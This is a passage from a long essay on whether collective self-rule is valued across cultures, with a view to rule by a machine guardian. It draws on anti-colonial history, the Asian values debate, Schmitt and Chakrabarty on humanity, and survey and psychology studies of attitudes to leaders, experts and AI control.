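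Persuasion cannot be the whole explanation, because resistance to foreign rule came before the idea of self-determination arrived. In 1895, the Moro Naba, emperor of Ouagadougou in what is now Burkina Faso, sent a message to a French captain who had come to offer a treaty. Mali's delegate read it out during the debate on Resolution 1514 at the UN General Assembly's *931st Plenary Meeting* (1960). The emperor said that his country was fine as it was, and that "I know what I need and what I want". He told the captain he was lucky to keep his head and should never come back. He had not learned this from Fichte. Similarly, the people of Yan did not need a theory to turn against Qi's army in the time of Mencius.

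The emperor was also defending his throne, and his subjects had not chosen him. He did not claim that his neighbours had the same right to be left alone. People have always resisted invaders, but that shared objection does not explain why the delegates of 1960 claimed a right for every people, including peoples they had never met.

The evidence for persuasion is best on this point. Libya's delegate at the UN General Assembly's *929th Plenary Meeting* (1960) credited the Atlantic Charter and the UN Charter with a "decisive" part in the movement against colonialism. He also said that people have the same ideals and reactions whatever their ethnicity or geography, and that colonised peoples who seemed to submit had only been waiting for a chance. He gave both explanations and saw no conflict between them. He was addressing the United Nations, though, so he had a reason to speak well of its charter.

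Borrowing is clearest where campaigners quoted Western sources directly. In 1906 Dadabhai Naoroji, presiding over the Indian National Congress, quoted the British prime minister's remark that good government could never be a substitute for government by the people themselves. Ho Chi Minh opened Vietnam's declaration of independence in 1945 with a line from America's. The turn to the left after 1919 also fits this explanation, because campaigners replaced Wilson with Lenin as their authority but kept the same demand. Eagleton, in *Nationalism and the Case of Ireland*, points out a drawback of borrowing. Colonised people claim a universal right in "essential but misleading terms", by presenting themselves as a nation of the kind the coloniser recognises, although colonial rule may have done much to make them one.

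New states also applied the principle selectively. At the UN General Assembly's *947th Plenary Meeting* (1960), in the final debate on Resolution 1514, an Indonesian delegate accused the Dutch of misusing self-determination to hold on to western New Guinea. Indonesia later took the territory, and in 1969 about a thousand Papuans selected by Indonesian officials voted unanimously to stay part of Indonesia. Most African governments refused to recognise Biafra, which tried to leave Nigeria in 1967. In 1975, President Habib Bourguiba of Tunisia dismissed the idea of self-determination for Western Sahara's "40,000 nomads" as an exaggeration.

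This suggests that many leaders valued their own people's freedom more than freedom from foreign rule in general, and so would fail the test of caring about self-rule on another people's planet. The new states may still have been sincere in their own case, just as Thomas Jefferson meant what he wrote about liberty even though he owned slaves.

### Empire as slavery

Getachew argues that English-speaking Black thinkers of the Atlantic world developed a critique of empire that produced a new right to self-determination, which protected peoples from domination. These thinkers included W. E. B. Du Bois, the Trinidadian writer George Padmore, and Kwame Nkrumah, who led Ghana to independence in 1957. In her account, they began from the history of New World slavery and described empire as a kind of enslavement. They saw its evil as domination, the power of one party to do as it liked with another.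 She rejects the usual story, in which an existing European principle gradually expanded to include everyone, and argues that Wilson's principle could never have grown into this new right.

Getachew seems right about the content. Smuts could use the principle to defend white rule, so turning it against that rule took more than extending it to more peoples. Her argument about its origins is weaker, since Nkrumah studied in Pennsylvania and Eric Williams, later prime minister of Trinidad, at Oxford, and both admired the United States as a model of federation. But they also learned from Black colleges, from Marcus Garvey and from each other, and where a person went to university does not settle where the idea came from. Another reason for caution is that these men were leaders. *Adom Getachew. Worldmaking After Empire*, a 2025 review of the book, notes that Williams looks rather conservative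 from the perspective of ordinary people.

The thinkers Getachew studies did not expect independence alone to end domination. On the night Ghana became independent, Nkrumah said that its independence meant nothing without the liberation of all Africa. A poor state that sold cocoa at prices set abroad could be formally independent and still be controlled by others. So Nkrumah and Williams tried to build federations in Africa and the West Indies. In the 1970s, Julius Nyerere of Tanzania and Michael Manley of Jamaica campaigned for a New International Economic Order, which would have redistributed wealth between states and given poor ones more say in the rules of trade. Getachew calls these efforts "worldmaking". Other leaders rejected the federations as too centralised, and the rich countries soon rejected the economic plan.

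A slave whose owner is kind is still a slave, so the objection to domination applies even to a good guardian who never abuses his power. Mali's delegate also made the comparison with slavery in 1960, but his other arguments were about bad motives, so a guardian who really was kind could answer them. When colonial powers pointed to their schools and hospitals, for example, he asked whether a farmer who calls a vet for a sick cow does so out of kindness or to protect his income.

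Few ordinary opponents of empire ever lived under a good one, so it is hard to know how much they would have given up for self-rule. The best evidence comes from people who said they would accept worse government in exchange for it. Manuel Quezon, the Philippine leader, is famous for preferring "a government run like hell by Filipinos" to one run like heaven by Americans. His reason was that Filipinos could always change a Filipino government, however bad it was. People who value self-rule only as a means to better government also want the power to remove their rulers, so his remark does not show that he valued self-rule for its own sake.

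Guinea's case is stronger because Guineans acted on their stated preference. In August 1958 Sékou Touré told Charles de Gaulle that Guinea preferred poverty in freedom to riches in slavery. The next month more than nine in ten voters chose independence over membership of a French-led community, knowing that France would withdraw its aid. France left almost at once, taking files and equipment. Guineans may still have expected to be better off in the long run, and Touré's wording favoured freedom by pairing riches with slavery. Even so, they accepted a certain loss for an uncertain gain, so they probably valued something besides the gain.

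A people can also reject domination without wanting to shape its own future. If nobody were in charge, it could escape domination and still have no shared direction. The anti-colonial thinkers wanted more than freedom from domination, since they had plans for their states, but the right they won does not require anyone to have a plan.

### "Asian values"

In the spring of 1993 Asian governments met in Bangkok to agree on a position before a world conference on human rights. In the Bangkok Declaration they accepted that human rights are universal, but asked others to bear in mind "national and regional particularities and various historical, cultural and religious backgrounds". They opposed using human rights to pressure states and making aid conditional on them. Asian campaigning groups had met there days earlier and issued their own declaration, in which they rejected culture as an excuse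 for violating rights.

The best-known defender of the governments' position was Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990. In "Culture Is Destiny", a 1994 interview with *Foreign Affairs*, he said that Eastern societies see the individual as part of a family, and that the state should not try to provide what the family provides best. He admired much about America but thought it had let individual rights grow at the expense of order. He was not convinced that one man, one vote was the best system, and suggested giving two votes to men over forty with families. He said he had no business telling Americans what was wrong with their system, but that they should not "foist" it on societies where it would not work.

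Kim Dae-jung, a South Korean opposition leader whom a military court had sentenced to death, replied in the same journal later that year. He argued that Mencius had anticipated John Locke by almost two thousand years, because Mencius taught that a king who governed badly lost Heaven's mandate and that the people then had the right to overthrow him. Mencius never gives the people that right, though Kim could fairly say that the tradition never required obedience to a tyrant. Kim also cited Tonghak, a Korean religious movement that taught that man is heaven. In 1894 its followers led a huge peasant revolt against an exploitative government and foreign powers. Kim thought the real obstacle to democracy in Asia was its rulers. South Koreans elected him president three years later.

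The economist Amartya Sen's "Human Rights and Asian Values" (1997) argues that Asia, with about 60 per cent of the world's people, has no set of values common to them all. Sen points out that Confucius did not recommend blind obedience, and that when a disciple asked how to serve a prince, Confucius advised telling him the truth even if it offended him. Sen also cites two emperors who defended religious tolerance in India, the Buddhist Ashoka and the Muslim Akbar, and observes that praise of order and discipline is as easy to find in Plato and Augustine as in Confucius. His examples show that Asian traditions contain ideas that support freedom, but not that these ideas were dominant, and Ashoka and Akbar, though tolerant, still ruled as emperors.

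Later events have weakened the simple form of Lee's thesis. *Persistent Conflicts between Confucianism and Democracy* (He 2017) records that Lee actively promoted Confucianism in the 1980s and 1990s, but that official support later declined, and Singapore now recruits its leaders with very high salaries. Places with a Confucian past have also gone in opposite political directions. In the 2019 scores for political and civil liberties from Freedom House, an American monitoring group, Taiwan has 93 out of 100, South Korea 83, Singapore 50 and China 10 (reproduced in Cheung, *An East Asian Theory of Democracy*). The 2017 paper still maintains that the conflict between Confucianism and democracy is real, and Cheung argues that East Asia has its own understanding of democracy, so culture may influence politics without determining it.

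The two sides both objected to outside control. In the Bangkok Declaration, the governments reaffirmed that all peoples have the right to self-determination. They added that this right applied to peoples under colonial or alien domination or foreign occupation, and that it must not undermine existing states. Lee did not want Americans choosing Singapore's institutions. Kim honoured peasants who had fought foreign powers as well as their own rulers. As He notes, the Chinese Confucian Jiang Qing denies that the people's will is the source of legitimacy, but he too wants China to build on Chinese foundations.

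Governments had an obvious interest in a rule against outside interference, because it protects whoever is in power. But Kim had no such interest in 1994, so self-interest cannot explain all of the agreement. It seems that a person can doubt that individuals should choose their rulers and still feel strongly that the rulers should not be foreign. This commitment is weaker than collective self-authorship, since it would allow a good guardian who belonged to the people he ruled, but it counts against a guardian from outside. For most of humanity, a machine built by an American or Chinese company would be foreign in the ordinary sense, even apart from not being human.

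### From peoples to humanity

One might extend the argument from a people ruled by a foreign power to humanity ruled by a machine. This assumes that humanity is the kind of group that can rule itself, a premise the anti-colonial movements did not supply. Humanity's self-rule may even conflict with the sovereignty those movements won, because humanity as a whole can decide very little if each of some two hundred states can refuse any decision it dislikes.

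The German jurist Carl Schmitt distrusted the word "humanity". In *The Concept of the Political*, which he revised in 1932, he adapted a line from the French anarchist Proudhon: "whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat". Schmitt held that politics depends on a distinction between friends and enemies. Humanity includes everyone, so it has no enemy, "at least not on this planet", and cannot fight a war. He concluded that a state claiming to fight for humanity is fighting its own war under a name that belongs equally to its opponent. The claim also implies that the opponent is outside humanity, which he thought permitted the worst cruelty.

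Colonised people had reason to agree with the first part of Schmitt's argument. Mali's delegate quoted the Martinican poet Aimé Césaire, who wrote that the men who conquered Mexico and Peru had at least not claimed to bring a superior order, and that talk of civilisation came later to cover greed. When the heads of an AI company say that humanity must control its own future, Schmitt would ask which humans will control it.

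Césaire drew a different conclusion from the same history. He complained that the West had never practised a true humanism, one "made to the measure of the world", which implies that such a humanism is possible. Schmitt joined the Nazi party in 1933, and the regime he served treated people as less than human without needing the word "humanity", so dropping the word protects nobody.

Weak states have also appealed to humanity against strong ones. In 1967 Malta, independent for three years, proposed that the ocean floor beyond national waters should belong to no state. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea calls the deep seabed "the common heritage of mankind" and gives the rights to its minerals to "mankind as a whole", with an international authority acting on its behalf. The United States, which had the companies and technology to mine the seabed, has never ratified the convention. This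 example fits poorly with Schmitt's claim that anyone who speaks of humanity is cheating, though it does not refute him, because an authority made up of governments could still serve the strongest of them.

Schmitt wrote that humanity has no enemy, at least on this planet. If humanity lacks political unity because it faces no outsider, a machine that ruled everyone would provide that outsider. This offers little comfort, because a people that first recognizes itself as a people under occupation has already lost the power to make the decision it wanted to make.

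Dipesh Chakrabarty, an Indian historian who teaches in Chicago, raises a less hostile doubt. In "The Climate of History" (2009) he argued that human beings have together become a geological force, able to change the climate for thousands of years. Yet nobody experiences being a species. People only infer it, like other facts in biology, and humanity cannot act as one political agent. On this account, humanity never decided to do the largest thing it has done together. Chakrabarty thinks a shared sense of catastrophe might produce a "we", but not a world spirit of the kind Hegel described.

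The human ecologists Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg objected in 2014 that even this treats humanity too much as a single actor. A small minority of people, mostly in rich countries, burned most of the fossil fuel, so blaming humanity hides those responsible. They have a good point about blame, but it doesn't carry over to control over the future, because people who did nothing to cause a danger may have the strongest claim to a say in how everyone deals with it.

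Chakrabarty's doubt once applied to nations too. Few people in 1900 thought of themselves as Nigerians, because Britain joined the territory together only in 1914. Nigerians became a political subject largely by campaigning to govern themselves. Humanity might become a political subject in the same way, by making decisions, and it has already made a few. A campaign under the World Health Organization had eradicated smallpox by 1980, and every state has ratified the 1987 agreement to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. But both decisions concerned narrow questions on which almost everybody's interests agreed, so they don't show whether people could choose together between very different futures.

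The worldmakers Getachew describes offer a more political answer, in which it would be enough for peoples to share institutions that none of them dominates, even if humanity has no single will. The delegates at Bandung were already thinking about humanity as a whole when they spoke of a "duty towards humanity" to call for the abolition of nuclear weapons, and complained that Asia and Africa had too few seats on the Security Council.

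They were asking for seats for governments, though, and many of those governments did not answer to their own people. States deciding everything together on equal terms would satisfy Nkrumah's objection to empire, but those states could still hand the future to a guardian by treaty without ever asking most of humanity.

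## What do people in different countries say about who should decide?

The governments that voted for self-determination in 1960 had asked few of their people what they thought. Pollsters have since asked many people about government, but nearly always about their own country and hardly ever about humanity as a whole. The answers can still show whether people in some cultures are more willing than people in others to let a wise ruler decide for them.

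### Being heard and choosing leaders

Mencius made the best-known case for a good ruler whom nobody elects, so China is a natural place to look for people who agree with him. In 2008 the Asian Barometer, a survey project that covers much of Asia, asked 5,098 people in mainland China to choose, from each of five pairs of statements, the one that should matter more to democratic politics. The political scientists Lu and Shi had written the pairs so that one statement described a procedure, such as an election, and the other described how a good guardian would behave. They reported the answers in *The battle of ideas and discourses before democratic transition* (2014).

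| Procedure | Chose it | Guardianship | Chose it | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, regular and competitive elections | 36.6% | Government considers people's interests | 46.2% | 17.2% |
| Freedom to criticise the government | 11.2% | Government pays close attention to people's opinions | 72.8% | 16.0% |
| Majority rule by popular vote | 9.7% | Government considers the majority's interests | 71.9% | 18.4% |
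| Several organisations compete for power | 10.5% | Government listens to other organisations | 59.3% | 30.2% |
| Choosing leaders strictly by votes | 38.0% | Appointing leaders for ability and character | 38.8% | 23.2% |

Almost three-quarters of the respondents valued a government that pays close attention to public opinion more than the freedom to criticise the government. But when asked how to pick leaders, about as many wanted to go strictly by votes as wanted to appoint people for their ability and character. At least one respondent in ten must have preferred both an attentive government and a vote on who runs it, and the true share was probably much higher. These people seem content to let a ruler listen and then decide, as long as they can choose the ruler.

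Support for voting also depended on the alternative. Only 9.7% chose majority rule by popular vote over a government that considers the majority's interests, but 38.0% chose selecting leaders by vote over selecting them by ability and character. Perhaps people were more willing to give up the vote for a good result than for a leader who might produce one. That would make sense for someone who values voting mainly as protection against bad rulers.

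Lu and Shi combined the answers into a single scale of how far each person understood democracy as guardianship. They left the last pair out of their main analysis because answers to it only weakly predicted answers to the other four. They report that including it does not change their findings. Leaving it out was statistically sound, but it removed the pair closest to the question of who should choose the rulers. The weak fit also suggests that people's views of how leaders should behave do not reliably predict their views of how leaders should come to power.

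Lu and Shi argue that the Communist Party has taught many Chinese people to understand democracy as guardianship, with help from Confucian tradition and from Leninism, in which a disciplined party leads the masses. People who scored high on the scale rated China as more democratic, and only 1.3% of all respondents said China was not a democracy.

The evidence about causes is weaker. Lu and Shi had no direct measure of Confucian belief, so they used people's decade of birth as a rough substitute. People born in the 1940s or earlier leaned most towards guardianship, but a single survey cannot show whether this came from their upbringing or their age. Better-educated people leaned slightly more that way, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Following the news had no direct effect, but people who followed it more were somewhat more willing to put the nation before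 the individual, and people with that attitude leaned towards guardianship.

### Guarded answers and a slippery word

People in an authoritarian state may hide what they think. Lu and Shi examined who avoided questions about how democratic China is, and found that these people seemed uninformed about politics rather than afraid. Lu and Shi admit that they cannot rule out fear. Their check also could not detect people who gave a safe answer instead of their real opinion.

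A list experiment can detect the second kind of caution. Each respondent sees several statements and reports only how many apply to them, and half of the respondents get one extra, sensitive statement. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement, without showing how any individual answered. Robinson and Tannenberg (2019), in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states*, used this method in China and estimated that direct questions overstated support for the regime by roughly 25 percentage points. People may speak more freely about what democracy means than about their own government. But freedom to criticise the government was one of the options in the 2008 survey, and choosing it in front of an interviewer could feel a little like criticising the government.

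Translation also makes survey answers harder to compare. The political scientist Tianjian Shi writes in *The Impact of Culture on Understandings of Democracy* that *minzhu*, the Chinese word for democracy, first meant "master of people" and referred to a ruler who made decisions for them. Translators gave it the Western sense only in 1864. When Shi asked what democracy means, a villager in Hebei province answered that the government allows people to express their opinions. A student in Beijing told him that ordinary people have the right to take part in politics, elect their leaders and replace the government. A pollster could file both answers under "participation", although the villager's definition includes no right to remove a government that ignores him.

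The wording of the question weakens the conclusions we can draw from the five pairs. Interviewers asked what matters to *democratic* politics, and a respondent might think the word refers to an attentive government while personally wanting much more.

Shi also analysed a survey from the early 2000s that asked people in mainland China and Taiwan to say in their own words what democracy meant to them. He classed 20.4% of the mainlanders' answers and 9.1% of the Taiwanese answers as minben, the Confucian idea of government for the people's good. About a tenth in each place mentioned elections or checks on power, although Taiwan had by then been democratic for some fifteen years. Shi takes this as a sign that culture outlasts institutions. But the minben share in Taiwan was less than half the mainland's, so the figures fit just as well with institutions slowly changing what people think. The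 survey also offers little support for the idea that most Chinese people hold a Confucian theory of government, since four in five mainlanders gave some other answer or none.

Lu and Shi also had no comparison group. Their Chinese respondents preferred an attentive government to the freedom to criticise it or competition for power, but people elsewhere might have preferred it just as strongly. A worldwide survey from the spring of 2026 suggests that people in many countries care most about what government delivers. According to Democracy Without Borders' *Survey* (2026), pollsters for the annual Democracy Perception Index asked more than 94,000 people in 98 countries about the main purpose of democracy. The top answer was improving living standards and well-being in 62% of the countries, and freely choosing the government in only 10%.

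### The morally upright leader

Later researchers have tried to find out which parts of Confucianism, if any, go with doubts about democracy. In *Confucian Culture and Democratic Values*, Huang (2024) used an Asian Barometer survey of six East Asian societies to examine four sets of values separately. People who placed more value on authority and family obligations held weaker democratic values, while those who valued harmony held stronger ones. Putting the group before the individual made no difference. Averaging the four would have hidden these differences, and could have shown either a negative link between Confucianism and democratic values or no link, depending on how many questions the survey asked about each set.

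The Asian Barometer asks whether people can let morally upright leaders decide everything. Some researchers count agreement as a sign of Confucian political values, and others count it as a sign of weak democratic values. Anyone who uses such questions to measure both will find that Confucians are less democratic, because the two measures partly overlap.

The same question comes closest of any in these surveys to the good guardian case. In *Democratic regime support in Taiwan and South Korea*, Schafferer (2026) analysed the project's sixth round, with 2,747 respondents in the two societies. Of these, 26% would let morally upright leaders decide everything and 72% would not. Fewer would replace parliament and elections with a strong leader (18%) or experts (12%).

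Schafferer sorted respondents into seven groups by their answers. In the group he calls majoritarian democrats, about a fifth of the sample, half would let morally upright leaders decide everything, but only 3% would abolish parliament and elections for a strong leader. Presumably they imagined an elected leader whom they trusted and could later vote out. If so, many people who seem to welcome a guardian are only expressing trust in good politicians, and fewer than 26% would accept a guardian they could never remove.

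Taiwan and South Korea share a Confucian past, but their people view democracy differently. About 40% of Taiwanese respondents were in a group that supports democracy but worries about social order, compared with 6% of South Koreans. South Koreans were about twice as likely as Taiwanese to be majoritarian democrats.

### Leaders, experts and representatives

Pollsters have compared many more countries by asking simpler questions. Pew Research Center's *Attitudes toward different types of government systems* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which people in 24 countries judged whether each of five systems would be a good way to run their country. Median approval across the countries was 77% for rule by elected representatives, 70% for citizens voting directly on major issues, 58% for rule by experts instead of elected officials, 26% for rule by a strong leader free of parliament and the courts,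 and 15% for rule by the army.

Respondents rated each system separately, so they could approve of several. In a country where 77% like elected representatives and 58% like experts deciding in their place, at least 35% must like both. These people may think either arrangement would do, or they may want experts to have more influence on elected politicians. The wording probably matters too, because expert rule is much less popular when the question spells out what people would lose. Pew asked about experts making decisions according to what they think best for the country, and about four in ten approved even where this was least popular. The Asian Barometer asked about getting rid of elections and parliaments to let experts decide, and only 12% agreed in Taiwan and South Korea.

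Opinions vary within both Europe and Asia, so a simple contrast between East and West fits poorly. About eight in ten people approved of expert rule in both Hungary and India, compared with about four in ten in France. Asian countries also differ on rule by a strong leader. The Wire's *India Leads in Support for Autocracy, Military Rule Among Surveyed Nations* reports Pew figures of 67% approval in India, up from 55% in 2017, and 51% in Indonesia. Majorities in Japan and South Korea rejected the idea, as did majorities in Britain, Poland and the United States, though at least a quarter of people approved in each of these five countries.

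Europeans and East Asians also give similar answers to questions about dictatorship. RBC-Ukraine's *Europe's drift toward dictatorship, experts explain dangers* (2026) reports that 22% of people in five European countries said in late 2025 that a dictatorship can be better than democracy in certain circumstances. In Schafferer's data, 18% of Taiwanese and South Koreans thought that an authoritarian government can sometimes be preferable. The questions differ, so the four-point gap means little, but the figures do not show more support for authoritarian government in the region with a Confucian heritage.

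Attachment to authority, family and duty to society, which politicians once called Asian values, is not especially common in East Asia. In World Values Survey answers from 2017 to 2022, people in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa held these values more strongly on average than East Asians did, and Japan ranked very low.

Support for a strong leader varies more closely with a country's wealth than with whether it is Eastern or Western. Pew Research Center found less support in countries with a higher GDP per person, and in 15 of the 24 countries surveyed, people with less education were more likely to approve. The United States was an exception, with the highest GDP per person in the survey but more support for a strong leader than about half of the other countries. Age can matter as much as nationality. In Pew's 2017 survey, support for expert rule was 18 points higher among young people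 than among their elders in Japan, and 19 points higher in Australia.

### How much does a strong leader's support mean?

The World Values Survey, which academics have run in rounds since the 1980s, shows more support for a strong leader than Pew's surveys do. Its question describes a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections. Democracy Digest's *World Values Survey confirms democracy's long-term, but fragile appeal* quotes a writer who puts worldwide support at 52%, up from 38% in 2009. Democracy Digest's *Rift in democratic attitudes opening up across the world*, drawing on *The Economist*, puts support at more than two-fifths, though only about a tenth of respondents called democracy a bad thing. Some of the rise may come from changes in which countries are surveyed each round. Both figures seem to come from rounds before the eighth, which is dated 2024–2026.

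Small differences in method can matter as much as differences between countries. In early 2025 the British broadcaster Channel 4 released a poll in which about half of young adults seemed to want a strong leader who could ignore parliament and elections. King's College London's *Do Gen Z really want a dictatorship?* (2025) compared this with a very similar question in the British Election Study, a large academic survey, where only 13% of the same generation had agreed in 2024. The two results differed by nearly 40 points, about as much as India differs from Pew's median country.

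People's answers also depend on who is in power. According to Good Authority's *More Republicans now support "strong leaders" who "bend the rules"* (2026), American Democrats became slightly more supportive of rule-bending leaders while Joe Biden was president, and by 2023 more Democrats than Republicans approved of them. Republican support rose after Donald Trump returned to office. These respondents were apparently thinking about a particular leader rather than whether leaders should be able to ignore the rules.

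Satisfaction with democracy changes even faster. In Pew Research Center's *Americans are more dissatisfied with how their democracy is working* (2026), the share of South Koreans satisfied with their democracy rose from 28% to 61% in one year, too quickly to reflect a change in culture. During that year, the country replaced an impeached president in an early election.

### Control over machines

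Few surveys compare countries on whether machines should decide. In 2021 researchers at IE University in Spain asked people in 11 countries about replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm that would have access to their data. About half of the Europeans were in favour, including 66% of Spaniards, while 69% of British respondents were against. In China 75% liked the idea, and in the United States 60% opposed it. The answers varied about as widely within Europe as between China and the West. Most respondents had never used a system capable of doing the job, and the survey did not ask about handing over the whole government.

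*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) looks for a psychological explanation of such differences. Psychologists distinguish an independent model of the self, in which a person acts on the surrounding world, from an interdependent one, in which people and their surroundings shape each other. Ge and colleagues expected people with an independent model to want control over AI and people with an interdependent model to want a connection with it. In a pilot study, participants saw pictures of two arrows of different sizes running between a person and the environment. European Americans tended to prefer pictures in which the person has more influence, while Chinese respondents tended to prefer those in which the environment has more.

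The main study compared 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each read about one of six imagined AI systems, which managed a home, a person's well-being, a team, a pupil's learning, endangered wildlife or a production line. They rated how important it is for people to control what the AI does, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The averages were 4.21 for European Americans, 4.08 for African Americans and 3.72 for Chinese respondents. The gap of 0.49 between European Americans and Chinese respondents is about half a standard deviation, so the two groups' ratings overlapped a great deal. The Chinese average was also well above the middle of the scale. The two groups differed much more in how much they wanted to feel connected to the AI, with averages of 2.61 for European Americans and 3.81 for Chinese respondents.

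In a set of forced choices, about three-quarters of Chinese respondents wanted AI to have autonomy, compared with 28% of European Americans. When asked whether people or the AI should set the terms of their interactions, 52% of Chinese respondents and 20% of European Americans chose the AI. This is some evidence that Chinese respondents were more comfortable with AI having a will of its own. But letting a home-management system set the terms of a conversation doesn't imply letting it set the terms of government, and respondents could presumably still switch the system off.

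The samples also differed in ways unrelated to tradition. The Chinese respondents were younger and reported higher incomes relative to their country, and 70% of them were men, compared with 46% of the European Americans. The researchers excluded about a third of the Chinese participants for failing attention checks, but only a tenth of the European Americans. After adjusting for age, sex, income and familiarity with AI, a gap of 0.44 in the importance of control remained. The groups were small and recruited online, so the result is stronger evidence about the participants than about China.

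Another problem with ratings is the reference-group effect, in which people rate themselves or their wishes by comparison with the people around them. Someone who cares more about control than their neighbours do may call it "extremely important", while someone with the same attitude in a place where everybody cares about it may call it only "important". Measured differences between countries can therefore shrink, disappear or even reverse.

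King, Murray and colleagues showed how serious this can be in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004). They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to deal with issues that mattered to them. The Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexicans, who had recently voted out a party that had ruled for seventy years. Respondents also rated imaginary people on the same scale, including a man who lacked clean water, could not vote and suffered in silence. More than 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. When the researchers compared people's ratings of themselves with their ratings of the imaginary people, the Mexicans had much more say than the Chinese. Ge and colleagues did not make this kind of adjustment, so the true gap between their groups could be larger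 or smaller than 0.49.

### Do people value deciding for its own sake?

Majorities in all 24 countries Pew surveyed support representative democracy. This is not evidence that people there, even in the West, hold the ideal of collective self-authorship, because people can want elections, or control over AI, only for the results. Answers about satisfaction with democracy and about leaders who bend the rules are not evidence of it either, because they depend so much on recent events.

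The question about the purpose of democracy looks more useful because respondents had to choose between living standards and freely choosing the government. But asking about a purpose invites answers about results. The published figures also count the top answer in each country, so a large minority may have chosen something else even where living standards came first.

Questions that make people weigh democracy against something else are a better measure of how much they value it. The Asian Barometer asks people to choose between democracy and economic development. In its fifth round (2018–2022), people in seven Asian societies who agreed more with Confucian ideas about politics and society were no less likely to call democracy suitable for their country, but more likely to put development first. This shows that they would give up democracy more easily, but not that they value it only for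 its results. Someone can value democracy for itself and still trade it for a better income, especially if they are poor.

These questions are better at finding people who do not value choosing their rulers than people who do. A Chinese respondent who would rather have leaders appointed for their character would give up a vote for the mere prospect of good rule, and so probably does not value the vote very highly for its own sake. A respondent who preferred votes may value choosing, or may just have wondered who would judge the candidates' character.

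The best evidence on the other side is that 72% of Taiwanese and South Koreans would not let leaders decide everything even if they were morally upright. The question specified upright leaders, which removes one of the usual reasons for wanting a check on power. But an upright leader can be incompetent, and respondents may have doubted that any leader would stay upright with that much power. Taiwan and South Korea are also two of the richest democracies in Asia, so their citizens may have learned to expect a say. Still, Mencius's ideas helped to form both societies, and most respondents would not give that much power even to the kind of ruler he considered ideal.

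None of these questions was about who should decide for humanity. Someone in China who wants leaders to be appointed for their good character probably imagines a Chinese leader, and might be appalled if a foreigner or a machine were appointed. A French voter who insists on electing the president may not care whether the people who decide how the world uses AI are elected.

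## Is taking part in a decision valued for its own sake everywhere?

Surveys rarely show whether people want to decide or only want the good results they expect from deciding, because in ordinary life the two usually occur together. Some experimenters try to separate them by giving everyone the same task or rule and varying only who chose it. Others let people give up money to keep the right to decide, and check whether they give up more than deciding could earn them.

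Much of the early work took place in the United States, where most people believe that having choices promotes health and happiness (Patall, Cooper and Robinson, 2008). People from other backgrounds have not always reacted as Americans did.

### When mother chooses

Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper ran the best-known of these comparisons, with Anglo American and Asian American children aged seven to nine. According to Stanford Magazine's *Planet Cardinal*, their "Mom study" reflected some of Iyengar's own feelings about being Sikh American. Ethan Zuckerman, who wrote up a talk by Iyengar, says the children solved anagrams with markers in San Francisco's Japantown. One group chose their own anagrams and markers. An experimenter the children did not know chose for the second group, and told the third that their mothers had chosen. The second and third groups received the same materials the first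 group had picked, so any difference had to come from who the children thought had chosen.

Iyengar and Lepper (1999), in *Rethinking the Value of Choice*, report that Anglo American children were less motivated whenever someone else chose for them. Asian American children were most motivated when someone they trusted chose for them, either an authority figure or, in a second study, their peers. According to Iyengar, they did worst when a stranger chose.

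The Asian American children in the study did care who chose, and they ranked a stranger's choice below their own, though people often cite the study as evidence that Asians care less about choosing. Hernandez and Iyengar propose in *What Drives Whom?* that people from cultures that stress interdependence see agency as something they exercise with others more than alone. If so, a girl whose mother chose the anagrams may have felt that "we" chose them. That would be encouraging for collective self-authorship, which also requires people to regard many decisions as their own when others mostly made them.

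But a mother is also a guardian whom the child did not choose and cannot remove, so the same result could show that some children are happy to have a good guardian. The experiment cannot distinguish between these readings. It also measured how keenly children worked, and a child may work hard to please her mother without having any view about who ought to choose. Both groups were growing up in the United States, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about children in Asia.

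Choosing may also mean different things to different people. In six studies with middle-class Indians and North Americans, *Let your preference be your guide* (Savani, Markus and Conner, 2008) found that the North Americans' choices followed their personal preferences more closely. Someone who chooses a career partly to suit her parents has still chosen it. The wish to express oneself may therefore be more Western than the wish to make one's own decisions.

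### Consulted or ignored

Psychologists use "voice" to mean the chance to give one's views before a decision is made. American studies had repeatedly found that people resent decisions in which they had little voice. Brockner, Ackerman and colleagues (2001), in *Culture and Procedural Justice*, suspected that this resentment depends on power distance, the extent to which people accept unequal power as a natural part of society.

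In the first study, 136 business students at Columbia University and 118 students on a trade programme in China imagined working for a company going through large changes. Some read that their new manager repeatedly asked for their opinions, and others that he made decisions and then announced them. All of them then rated their commitment to the company. A second study used much the same story with 183 American and 114 Mexican students.

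| Participants | Manager announces | Manager consults | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (scale of 1 to 5) | 2.63 | 3.57 | 0.94 |
| China (1 to 5) | 3.27 | 3.60 | 0.33 |
| United States (1 to 7) | 3.05 | 4.56 | 1.51 |
| Mexico (1 to 7) | 3.80 | 4.81 | 1.01 |

All four groups preferred the manager who consulted, but the Americans minded much more when he did not. Part of the gap came from how people interpreted the story. The Chinese students rated the manager who announced his decisions 2.90 out of 5 for trying to involve them, while the Americans rated him 1.60. In the first study, Chinese students who were told nothing about how the manager made decisions were almost as committed (3.52) as those whose manager consulted, which suggests that they gave him the benefit of the doubt.

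The next two studies used real events. Students in Germany and Hong Kong recalled a dispute they had been in. In both places, students who had more say tended to be more satisfied with the outcome, but the correlation was stronger in Germany (0.70) than in Hong Kong (0.50). The Hong Kong students also scored higher on power distance, which the researchers measured partly by asking whether it is best to let the elites decide what is good for society. The last study took place at a pharmaceutical company in Guangzhou. Among employees who were less accepting of hierarchy, those who felt they had more say were more committed to the company and more satisfied with their jobs. Feeling they had a say made almost no difference among employees who accepted hierarchy more readily.

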